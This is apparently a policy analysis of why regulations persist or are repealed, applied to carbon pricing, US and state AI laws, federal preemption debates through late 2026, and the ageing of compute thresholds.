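*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris 1995; journal version 1999) argues that the power of the interest groups that benefit from a bad policy doesn't fully explain its survival, though economists often cite it. Farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so having the policy must make its defenders stronger or make it harder to remove.

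Their answer is investment that a company cannot recover. In their model, a company works in one of two sectors and pays each time it switches. A government policy makes the second sector more profitable, and the company can offer a politician contributions to keep the policy.

Suppose an accounting firm earns $10 million a year from ordinary audits. It could specialise in auditing AI developers instead, and would then earn $16 million if the law required such audits and $2 million if it did not. Switching in either direction costs $4 million. The danger from AI has passed, so the audit rule now costs everyone else $20 million a year with no benefit. The politician will accept $2 of loss to society for each $1 in contributions.

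| In the year of the decision | Firm has not specialised | Firm has already specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from having the rule | $2 million | $10 million |
| Society's net loss from the rule | $18 million | $10 million |
| Contribution the politician needs | $9 million | $5 million |
| Result | No rule | The rule stays |

The firm that has not specialised would have to pay to switch, so it gains $16 million − $10 million − $4 million = $2 million from the rule. The specialised firm has already paid and would have to pay again to go back, so it gains $16 million − $10 million + $4 million = $10 million. The rule's loss to society is also smaller once the firm has specialised, because repeal would make it pay to switch back. The rule therefore survives only because a previous government introduced it and the firm responded by specialising.

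If switching were free, the firm would gain $6 million from the rule in either case and the politician would need $7 million, so past policy would have no effect. The model implies that a policy should last longer when companies have sunk more money into adapting to it. In the model, politicians also have a reason to refuse a temporary policy that would benefit everyone for now, because they expect to be stuck with it, as the sceptic does in the theory of repealability.

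Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends on the assumption that only the company lobbies. If the people who paid for the policy were organised too, they could outbid its defenders.

### Reforms that change the politics around them

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to large US reforms after Congress passed them. It argues that the ones that last break up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups, and give new groups a reason to defend the change. Airline deregulation did this after 1978. Kelman describes how it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system, and drove the airlines that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines appeared, and carriers invested in routes that made sense only without the old controls. By then, few people were left to campaign for bringing regulation back.

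The tax reform of 1986 removed many special deductions in return for lower rates, but its old opponents remained, both the industries that wanted deductions and the congressional committees that could grant them. Mehrotra and Bayer describe the result as an unravelling, although Congress never completely overturned the reform.

A policy can also create its own opponents. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) calls this self-undermining feedback and says analysts should consider it before recommending a policy. In 1988 Congress added protection against very large medical bills to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Beneficiaries began paying for it before they received most of the benefits, and better-off ones paid an income tax surcharge. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business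 of Government. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that Medicare itself had become a great political success.

Freitas-Groff found that policies did not build their own support, which seems to contradict this. But the referendums he studied covered many subjects, and most probably required no large investment from anyone. Patashnik chose big economic and social reforms, which gave people more reason to adapt. His case studies are better evidence of how reforms gain defenders than of how often they do.

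### Carbon prices and vehicle standards

Climate policy allows a closer comparison of instruments, because governments have used taxes, permits and standards against the same harm.

| Policy | How it worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Large emitters paid a fixed price per tonne from July 2012 | Parliament repealed it in July 2014 |
| Canada's consumer carbon charge | Raised fuel prices from 2019, with most of the money returned to households | The cabinet set the rate to zero from April 2025 |
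| Canada's industrial carbon price | Large emitters pay for emissions above a benchmark and earn credits below it | The government kept it in 2025 |
| Washington State's cap-and-invest programme | The state has capped emissions and auctioned permits since 2023 | Voters rejected repeal in November 2024, by about 62 per cent to 38 |
| US greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles | Limited emissions per mile, starting with 2012 models | The Environmental Protection Agency revoked them in February 2026 |

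Australia's Senate voted on 17 July 2014, by 39 to 32, to repeal the country's carbon price. Tony Abbott had promised to abolish it before it began, and he became prime minister in September 2013. A company that believed him had little reason to buy cleaner equipment, so it would have had little to lose from repeal. A credible threat to repeal a policy can therefore prevent investments that would have given companies a reason to defend it. Zhang and co-authors describe a related problem in the United States, where companies must often make irreversible decisions before they know whether an agency's rule will survive the courts or a new president.

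After the repeal, Australia returned to stricter carbon regulation in 2023, when a Labor government tightened emission limits on large industrial sites and let them trade credits. Some policies in Freitas-Groff's data followed a similar path, failing once and coming back later.

Canada's consumer and industrial carbon charges came from the same 2018 statute, but only the industrial one survived. Both put a price on carbon, so the difference lay in who paid and who would lose from repeal. By 2024 the consumer charge was C$80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, adding about 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol. Many households received more in rebates than they paid, but drivers saw the charge at every filling station. Mark Carney ended it on his first day as prime minister in March 2025, using the cabinet's power to set the rate, before Parliament had voted on repeal. The industrial charge was less visible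 to voters, and companies that had cut their emissions held credits that would lose their value without it.

In Washington, voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature passed an emissions cap in 2021, and voters refused to repeal it in 2024. By then the auctions had raised more than $2 billion for transport, clean energy and other projects, so opponents of repeal could name what the state would lose. The two earlier proposals were different policies from the cap, so the votes do not prove that people changed their minds, but they are consistent with the general advantage that existing policies have over proposed ones.

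The American vehicle standards rested on a 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency that greenhouse gases endanger public health. As Coate and Morris would predict, Tesla asked the agency to keep the finding. The company had earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling regulatory credits of various kinds to other car makers. The agency still withdrew the finding and the standards together in 2026, without a vote in Congress, and opponents challenged the decision in court.

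Congress can also cancel a standard with a simple majority in the Senate, because the Congressional Review Act exempts votes on recent agency rules from the usual 60-vote requirement. In May 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 44 under this act to cancel federal permission for California's rule on zero-emission cars, even though its parliamentarian had advised that the act did not apply.

### Are taxes repealed more often than standards?

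Ragusa reports that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed. This is the most direct evidence on which policies get repealed, but it covers all kinds of tax law, from wartime levies to income tax schedules, and does not compare a tax on a harm with a standard against the same harm.

Congress also revises taxes often. Doernberg and McChesney show in *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform* that reforms became more frequent and less durable in the 1970s and 1980s. Legislatures can adjust a tax rate by small amounts more easily than they can a ban. Freitas-Groff found signs that defeated tax proposals often return later in a weaker form. A particular rate may therefore be short-lived even where the tax survives.

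The Affordable Care Act contained both rules and taxes. In 2017 Congress cut its penalty for going without insurance to zero, and in 2019 it repealed the law's taxes on medical devices, health insurers and expensive employer health plans. The rule that forbids insurers to turn away people who are already ill is still in force, but so are the law's extra taxes on high earners, which bring in far more money. The repealed taxes had well-organised opponents, including unions, employers and the taxed industries.

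Counting repeals can also mislead, because the policies that passed are not a random sample of those that legislators might have passed. Suppose 100 legislatures regulate the same danger, with strong support in 50 and weak support in the other 50. The chance of repeal is 10 per cent where support is strong and 40 per cent where it is weak, whether the policy is a tax or a standard. Taxes are hard to pass, so only ten legislatures choose one, all with strong support, and the other 90 choose standards. On average, 10 per cent of the taxes and about 27 per cent of the standards would be repealed, even though the choice between them has no effect on the chance of repeal.

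On average, one of the ten taxes (10 per cent) would then be repealed. Of the 90 standards, 24 (27 per cent) would be repealed: four of the 40 in places with strong support and 20 of the 50 in places with weak support. Standards would look almost three times as fragile as taxes, even though the choice of instrument had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if a narrow majority pushed a tax through just before losing power, because its quick repeal would make taxes look fragile.

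Freitas-Groff's method compares policies that passed with similar ones that failed, which doesn't correct for the reasons some states chose taxes and others chose standards. A good test of the two instruments would need many taxes and standards that targeted the same harm and had similar support when they passed. The climate cases are too few and too different for such a test, so the evidence so far doesn't show that either instrument generally lasts longer.

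### Repeal by a new majority

According to the theory of repealability, supporters give up a clumsy rule more readily than an efficient one. The theory applies only while repeal requires their consent, and most of the repeals that Ragusa and Birkhead explain happened after the supporters had lost power.

In March 2014, Labor and the Greens still controlled Australia's Senate and rejected repeal of the carbon price. New senators took their seats in July, and the repeal passed. The March vote fits what the theory predicts for an efficient tax whose supporters have a veto. But a test of the theory would also have to show whether Labor and the Greens would have given up a less efficient standard, and there was no such vote. The July vote doesn't test the theory either, since a new majority can repeal an efficient rule as easily as an inefficient one.

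Cases where earlier supporters had to agree to the repeal are more useful. Mayhew and Yan count 32 states that had passed their own bans on alcohol by the time the states ratified the national ban in 1919. To repeal the national ban, 36 of the 48 states had to approve, so at least 20 of those 32 had to consent, and they had done so by the end of 1933. The ban was a crude and expensive instrument, which fits the theory. But fourteen years had passed, and many of the voters and politicians were different people.

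Two other cases fit the theory less well. Congress both passed and repealed the 1988 Medicare law with Democrats controlling both houses and a Republican as president. In Canada, the Liberal Party ended the consumer charge it had introduced. Under the theory, both groups of supporters should have kept a charge that raised money. Instead, they gave it up under pressure from the people paying it, not because the original problem had gone away. The theory leaves out voters, which is a serious omission for visible charges.

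### Who would defend an AI audit law?

Auditors are the most obvious candidates to defend an audit requirement. A firm that had hired machine-learning specialists and built secure testing facilities would lose much of that investment if Illinois dropped its requirement. If audits cost each of ten developers $5 million a year, as in the earlier example, auditors would take in $50 million a year. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, they would have $10 million a year in profit to protect. Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes separate state AI laws, started with more than $100 million.

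Coate and Morris's assumption that only a policy's beneficiaries lobby is wrong for frontier AI, because the developers who pay for the rules are few, rich and well organised. If developers were determined to get an audit law repealed, the auditors who benefit from it could not outspend them.

Developers may be less interested in repealing a law once they have adapted to it. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on the systems it needs to comply and then $2 million a year to run them. Defeating the law before it passes would save the developer both costs. Once it has built the systems, repeal would save only the $2 million a year, and would also free less careful rivals from the same duties. Some developers might prefer to keep the law, particularly if customers or insurers rely on the audit reports.

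A disclosure duty requires less investment than an audit, so it creates fewer defenders of this kind. Researchers and journalists use the published frameworks, and New York's new AI office has a budget and staff that depend on its law. But households receive no payment or service that they would miss the way older people would miss Medicare. The state laws also have not broken up any old arrangement the way airline deregulation did, since the developers are as powerful as before.

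The low cost of disclosure rules may protect them from repeal better than their supporters can. Few voters will notice the cost, and developers have little to gain from publicly fighting a duty to publish documents they mostly published already. Many of the policies in Freitas-Groff's data lasted because nobody bothered to revisit them. AI laws are unlikely to be left alone while Congress is debating whether to displace the state ones. Illinois's first compulsory audits are not due until 2028, and if Congress displaced that requirement before then without requiring audits of its own, hardly any auditors would yet have a business to defend.

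## Changes of government and the fate of AI rules since 2023

A party that passes an AI law may lose power before the law has done much good. To protect the law, the party can design the policy, or the agency that runs it, to be hard for later governments to change. Political scientists call this insulation. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) describes how the US Congress does this by giving agency heads fixed terms, requiring commissions to include members of both parties, writing detailed statutes, and letting some agencies bypass the president's budget review.

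Insulating an agency so that opponents cannot easily redirect it also makes it hard for supporters to improve. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups in power accept this drawback when they fear losing office. If a law lists exactly which tests an AI regulator must require, officials cannot swap in easier tests, nor can they replace a test that developers have learned to pass. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast made the related point that procedures limit what an agency can do. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, notes that such limits bind future politicians as well as current officials.

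### Locking a policy in or leaving a way out

The theory of repealability seems to predict the opposite, since it describes a sceptic who accepts a clumsy rule because it will be easier to remove. The outcome depends on whose consent the law needs. A party that can legislate alone has no reason to make repeal easy for its opponents, so it makes the policy hard to undo. If it needs a sceptic's vote, the sceptic will object to features that would keep the policy in force after he wants it repealed.

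In the United States, a party can normally pass a safety standard alone only if it holds the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats. Neither party has held all three since early 2010. Insulation in Moe's sense should therefore be rare in federal AI law, but it is easier in a state legislature without a 60 per cent rule.

Bargains can also include insulation against later changes. In Lewis's account of later work by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, the House, the Senate and the president may all want a new policy but fear that one of them, usually the president, will change it alone afterwards. Detailed procedures make their promises not to do so believable. The FRONTIER Act has a clause of this kind, which would make the Act's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

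Moe found both motives in the law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. According to adambrown.info's reading notes on his *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, unions feared losing influence, so they added awkward provisions to force the agency to act, and business insisted on splitting up the agency's structure as a condition of compromise.

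### When opponents leave each other's policies alone

De Figueiredo questions whether fear of losing office always leads to insulation. In his simplest model, two groups compete for power over many periods. A group gains 1 in a period when only its own programme is in force, nothing when only its opponent's is, and β when both are. The winner of each election decides whether to abolish the other's programme. If it ever does, the other group retaliates whenever it holds power.

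Let *p* be a group's chance of winning each election and δ the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one.

1. If both groups always leave the other's programme alone, each gains β in every period, worth β/(1 − δ) in total.
2. If a winner abolishes the other's programme, it gains 1 now and an average of *p* in each later period, worth 1 + δp/(1 − δ).
3. The winner therefore leaves the programme alone if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − p).

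With δ = 0.9 and evenly matched groups, both cooperate if β is at least 0.55. If one group wins 80 per cent of elections, the stronger group cooperates only if β is at least 0.82, while the weaker group needs only 0.28. Close elections make cooperation easier because each side has more to fear from retaliation.

In his 2002 version, published under the same title, de Figueiredo adds that where many veto players can block a law, only groups with poor electoral prospects will insulate their policies, because a group that expects to return to power soon would itself suffer from the rigid rules. He concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare.

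Lewis studied US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that those insulated from the president lasted longer. He argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of agencies that Congress chose to insulate. Even a legal guarantee offers limited protection, since close to 60 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had closed, and a new majority can repeal the guarantee.

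### Two executive acts that did not last

With an election a year away, President Biden had good reason in 2023 to make his AI policy hard to reverse, but Republicans controlled the House, and he acted through Executive Order 14110 instead of legislation. The order could require developers to report without a new vote in Congress because it relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on large training runs, but did not finish it before the change of government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

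The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, set up within days of Biden's order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it was making voluntary agreements with developers to test models for national security risks, according to the National Law Review. Developers may have found it useful, and a new administration can often redirect an existing office more easily than it can build another.

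In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown new hacking abilities, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review. Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, the review was voluntary. Later that month, his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Presidents can therefore impose severe rules quickly, as well as revoke a predecessor's rules in a day.

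The AI Diffusion Rule lasted an even shorter time. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office, to control exports of advanced AI chips. The rule let close allies buy the chips almost freely and barred sales to countries such as China and Russia. Most other countries received a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, though some companies could qualify to build data centres outside the quota. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

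On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden companies and offend countries ranked below the closest allies. Chip companies had opposed the quotas and had spent little that depended on the quotas staying in place.

Biden's order required disclosure and the Diffusion Rule set quotas, but a new president could withdraw both without Congress. This is partly why members of Congress now want chip controls in a statute. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding restrictions to the yearly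 defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, so a later president could not restart them by changing a licensing policy.

### A moratorium that failed

In 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and some of them tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In May the House put it into a large budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium fits Moe's description of a majority that tries to bind its successors, since it would have outlasted two presidential elections and a later Congress would have needed a new law to end it early.

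The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but senators were less united than the count suggests. Supporters had tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years. After the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from that deal, even the moratorium's leading advocate voted to remove it. The moratorium failed because Republicans, who had enough votes to keep it, disagreed among themselves, not because of a Democratic filibuster.

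Later that year Trump asked Congress to override state AI laws through the defence bill. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, which favours a national law, names several Republicans who opposed the proposal because they thought it took too much power from the states. A party in control of government may be unable to protect a policy if its own members disagree about it.

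### What Executive Order 14365 achieved

On 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump used it to direct federal agencies to pressure the states. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

| Instruction to federal agencies | Recorded result |
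|---|---|
| Justice Department to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court | Formed in January 2026; no ruling against a state AI law by late November |
| Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days | Incomplete in May 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement | Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement in July 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | Incomplete in May 2026 |

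Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the trade commission's theory that federal law impliedly displaces state law where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law. Courts will decide the question, and a policy statement would not bind them the way an act of Congress does.

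The administration had more success in Utah, a state its own party controls. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a frontier AI bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. A state House committee approved the bill without dissent, but in February 2026 a White House office told the leader of the state Senate that it was "unfixable", and it went no further that year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

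Other states ignored the order. New York's March amendments kept the core of its law, and Illinois enacted a stricter law in July. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although an industry association had asked him to veto it. The order may have discouraged new laws in states friendly to the president, but as far as the record shows, it has not removed any of the frontier laws already enacted.

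### Colorado and Europe changed their laws without changing governments

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than frontier models as such. It required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to apply from February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it until the end of June 2026.

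Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that mainly requires companies to tell people when they are using AI. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship throughout, so a change of state government cannot explain the retreat. The federal government may have hastened it, but the first delay came four months before Trump's order. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and businesses had complained about its cost. The case partly fits the theory of repealability, because the party that had adopted a burdensome standard agreed to give it up. But under the theory, supporters give up a rule when it is less needed, and there is no sign that biased lending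 or hiring decisions had become less of a problem in Colorado.

The European Union also postponed strict rules before they applied. Its Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not prepare because the technical standards were late.

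The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began in August 2026 as planned. The Omnibus therefore weakened the AI Act, at least for a time, for a company that sells recruitment software, but not for the developer of the frontier model inside that software.

These cases suggest that timing also affects which rules survive. Colorado's law, the EU's high-risk rules and most of the Diffusion Rule all changed or disappeared before anyone had to comply. At that stage, companies have spent less on compliance, and fewer auditors and officials depend on the rules. But legislators tend to give the most controversial duties the latest starting dates, so those duties might have been vulnerable anyway.

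### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

If every member votes, and all Democrats vote together, an AI safety law would need the following support.

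| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could pass a tax with only their own votes through budget reconciliation, but the president could veto that too. A safety standard needs at least four Republican senators, and then either the president's signature or many more Republican votes to override a veto. The theory of repealability describes this situation, in which each side needs the other's consent. Republicans also need votes from the other party, because a law blocking state AI rules would need 16 Democratic senators and dozens of House Democrats.

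The president's consent is doubtful. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Some Democrats want much more than the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a new safety agency. Under the theory, legislators who disagree this widely may not agree on any instrument, even an efficient one.

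Members of both parties want to act on AI. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which Lau and colleagues say will help write AI bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a House seat in November and will soon vote on whether Congress should override it.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The hardest question for Congress is how a federal law would affect state laws. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. The federal bill has changed twice in ways that affect this question.

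| Version | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Displaces laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Bars new state duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Leaves more protective state laws in force and displaces weaker ones |

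The June draft was a trade between its two main sponsors. In Bullock's account, Jay Obernolte had supported the failed moratorium but accepted substantial federal duties, while Lori Trahan favoured more oversight but accepted broad limits on the states. Bullock thought the federal rules were the best yet proposed but that the limits made the draft harmful overall. He feared courts would interpret "specifically regulating" to cover more than the three frontier laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also objected to the draft's three-year freeze.

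The July bill met part of this criticism by displacing state rules only on subjects the federal law covered. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws already in force in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although the word "new" in the clause might seem to spare them. The summary gives no end date for the limit on state rules.

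Illinois could not require its yearly audit under the July ceiling, but under a floor it might still require the audit for a company that the federal duty does not cover, such as a retailer with high revenue but modest spending on AI. In either case, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably replace California's 15-day deadline.

Other comparisons would be harder. Suppose a state required reports within 48 hours but counted only incidents that killed someone. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its law would cover fewer incidents. Unless Congress specified who compares the two laws and whether to compare them clause by clause, courts would have to decide.

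A floor also changes what the sceptics get from the bargain. In an example with invented numbers, a developer pays $2 million a year to comply with each state's AI law and would pay $8 million to comply with a federal one. Half of each state's cost comes from duties stricter than the federal ones, and a floor would leave those stricter duties in place.

| States with AI laws | No federal law | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
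|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $8 million | $18 million |

The developer would prefer no federal law if there were three state laws, but would prefer either federal version to the status quo if there were ten. In the second case, a ceiling would save it six times as much as the other version. Each new state law therefore makes a national law more attractive to companies that otherwise oppose regulation. The November elections may lead to more state laws, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

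Industry says the costs of separate state rules are already high. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. However, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what companies spend on compliance.

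By the start of December, Trahan had published only an outline of the revised bill, so its exact effect on the states was unclear. Obernolte had not agreed to the bill, and Trahan might continue without him. That would be a large change from June, when the two wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI policy can last only if both parties write it. Trahan could still pass the bill in a Democratic House without Obernolte, but she would have one fewer ally to help win over four Republican senators and the president.

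*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate held on 1 December. Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. The industry association's chief executive expected some action but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia also criticised a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

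### Instrument or legal form?

Eight rules give some indication of what survives. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Instrument | Legal form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Disclosure | Executive order | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Quotas and licences | Agency rule | Withdrawn before most duties began |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Standard | Statute | Delayed, then replaced by a weaker law |
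| EU high-risk duties | Standard | Statute | Postponed |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Standard | Statute | In force |
| California SB 53 | Mainly disclosure | Statute | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly disclosure | Statute | Amended; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and audits | Statute | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |

Whether a rule survived tracks its legal form, executive act or statute, more closely than the choice of instrument. Both executive acts were gone within four months of a new president taking office, while all six sets of statutory duties survive at least in part. The closest comparison is between California's law and Biden's reporting duty, which also required developers to disclose information about models above 10^26 operations. The president could end the federal duty alone, but repealing the California law requires the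 legislature and normally the governor too.

The comparison is still loose because the list includes only one quota, the Diffusion Rule, and no tax. It cannot show whether a statutory tax or cap would last as long as a standard. Colorado and the EU also show that legislators can remove or delay much of a statute's effect without repealing it outright.

Statutes have also faced an easier test so far. The White House changed parties, and the new president opposed much of his predecessor's work. In the EU, the June 2024 election moved the European Parliament to the right soon after it had approved the AI Act, but a broad centrist coalition remained in charge. California, New York and Illinois have had Democratic governors and legislatures since they enacted their laws, so none of those laws has yet faced a hostile majority in its own state.

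## How technical progress ages a fixed compute threshold

Technical progress gradually makes a fixed compute threshold cover the wrong models. Developers train with more compute every year, so more models cross the threshold, including ordinary ones. They also learn to train more efficiently, so a dangerous capability that once took 10^26 operations can later appear in a model below the threshold.

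Moving the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but also more of the capable small ones, and lowering it would cover more of both.

### More models above the line

According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and at least 127 by 2024. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $100,000. If a legislature had used that threshold in 2017 to identify the world's largest models, by 2024 its law would have covered models that a small company could afford to train.

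By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the European threshold of 10^25, and could not rule out 22 more. The 33 included well-known models such as GPT-4, but also Inflection-2 and Aramco Metabrain AI. Only two had estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI called speculative. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers some of it from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

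Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed the total compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models much as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

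| End of year | Models above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Models above 10^26, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023, and its intervals contained every actual count. This is a weak test, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. The first half of 2025 is a better test. The midpoint between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 33. Above 10^26, the midpoint is three or four, and Epoch AI had found two. Epoch AI's page still showed the mid-2025 list in late November 2026, so it can't be used to check the forecast of 24 for the end of 2026.

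Indirect evidence suggests that the growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning's main source had forecast that the stock of computing power available for AI would grow 2.25-fold a year. Poleg's chart *Frontier training compute*, which uses Epoch AI's database, shows that the largest training runs were also still growing exponentially in August 2026.

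In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. Its median projection for 2030 was 235, and 61 even if investment levelled off. This forecast broadly agrees with Kumar and Manning's, but both used the same database, so they are not independent.

By early 2028, a model trained with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, will be far from the frontier. Epoch AI assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. Starting from Grok-3's level in February 2025, the largest run would use about 4.5 × 10^28 operations three years later, roughly 450 times the threshold.

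The extra models will matter more in Europe than in the United States. The main duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so 15 such companies with 81 models between them would have to produce 15 safety frameworks and a report for each model. The AI Act has no revenue test, so its regulators could receive a notification for each of 165 models, except any not offered in Europe.

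### Capability below the line

Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/g^t after *t* years. It reaches 10^25 when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts *g* between 3 and 60, citing Ho et al. (2024), Scher (2025) and Ho (2026). The table also includes an illustrative value of 6. Its last column shows when the same capability would take only 10^22 operations, about what a single Nvidia A100 chip can perform in a year.

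| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. He thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip.

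Estimates of *g* can differ this much because researchers may count different things. A narrow estimate covers only improvements in a model's initial training, while a broad one also counts better data and later training. Estimates also depend on the period they cover, because progress is uneven. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques, which appeared around September 2024, let developers cut initial training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance, though the saving varied between benchmarks. A study that includes this change will find faster progress than one whose data end before it.

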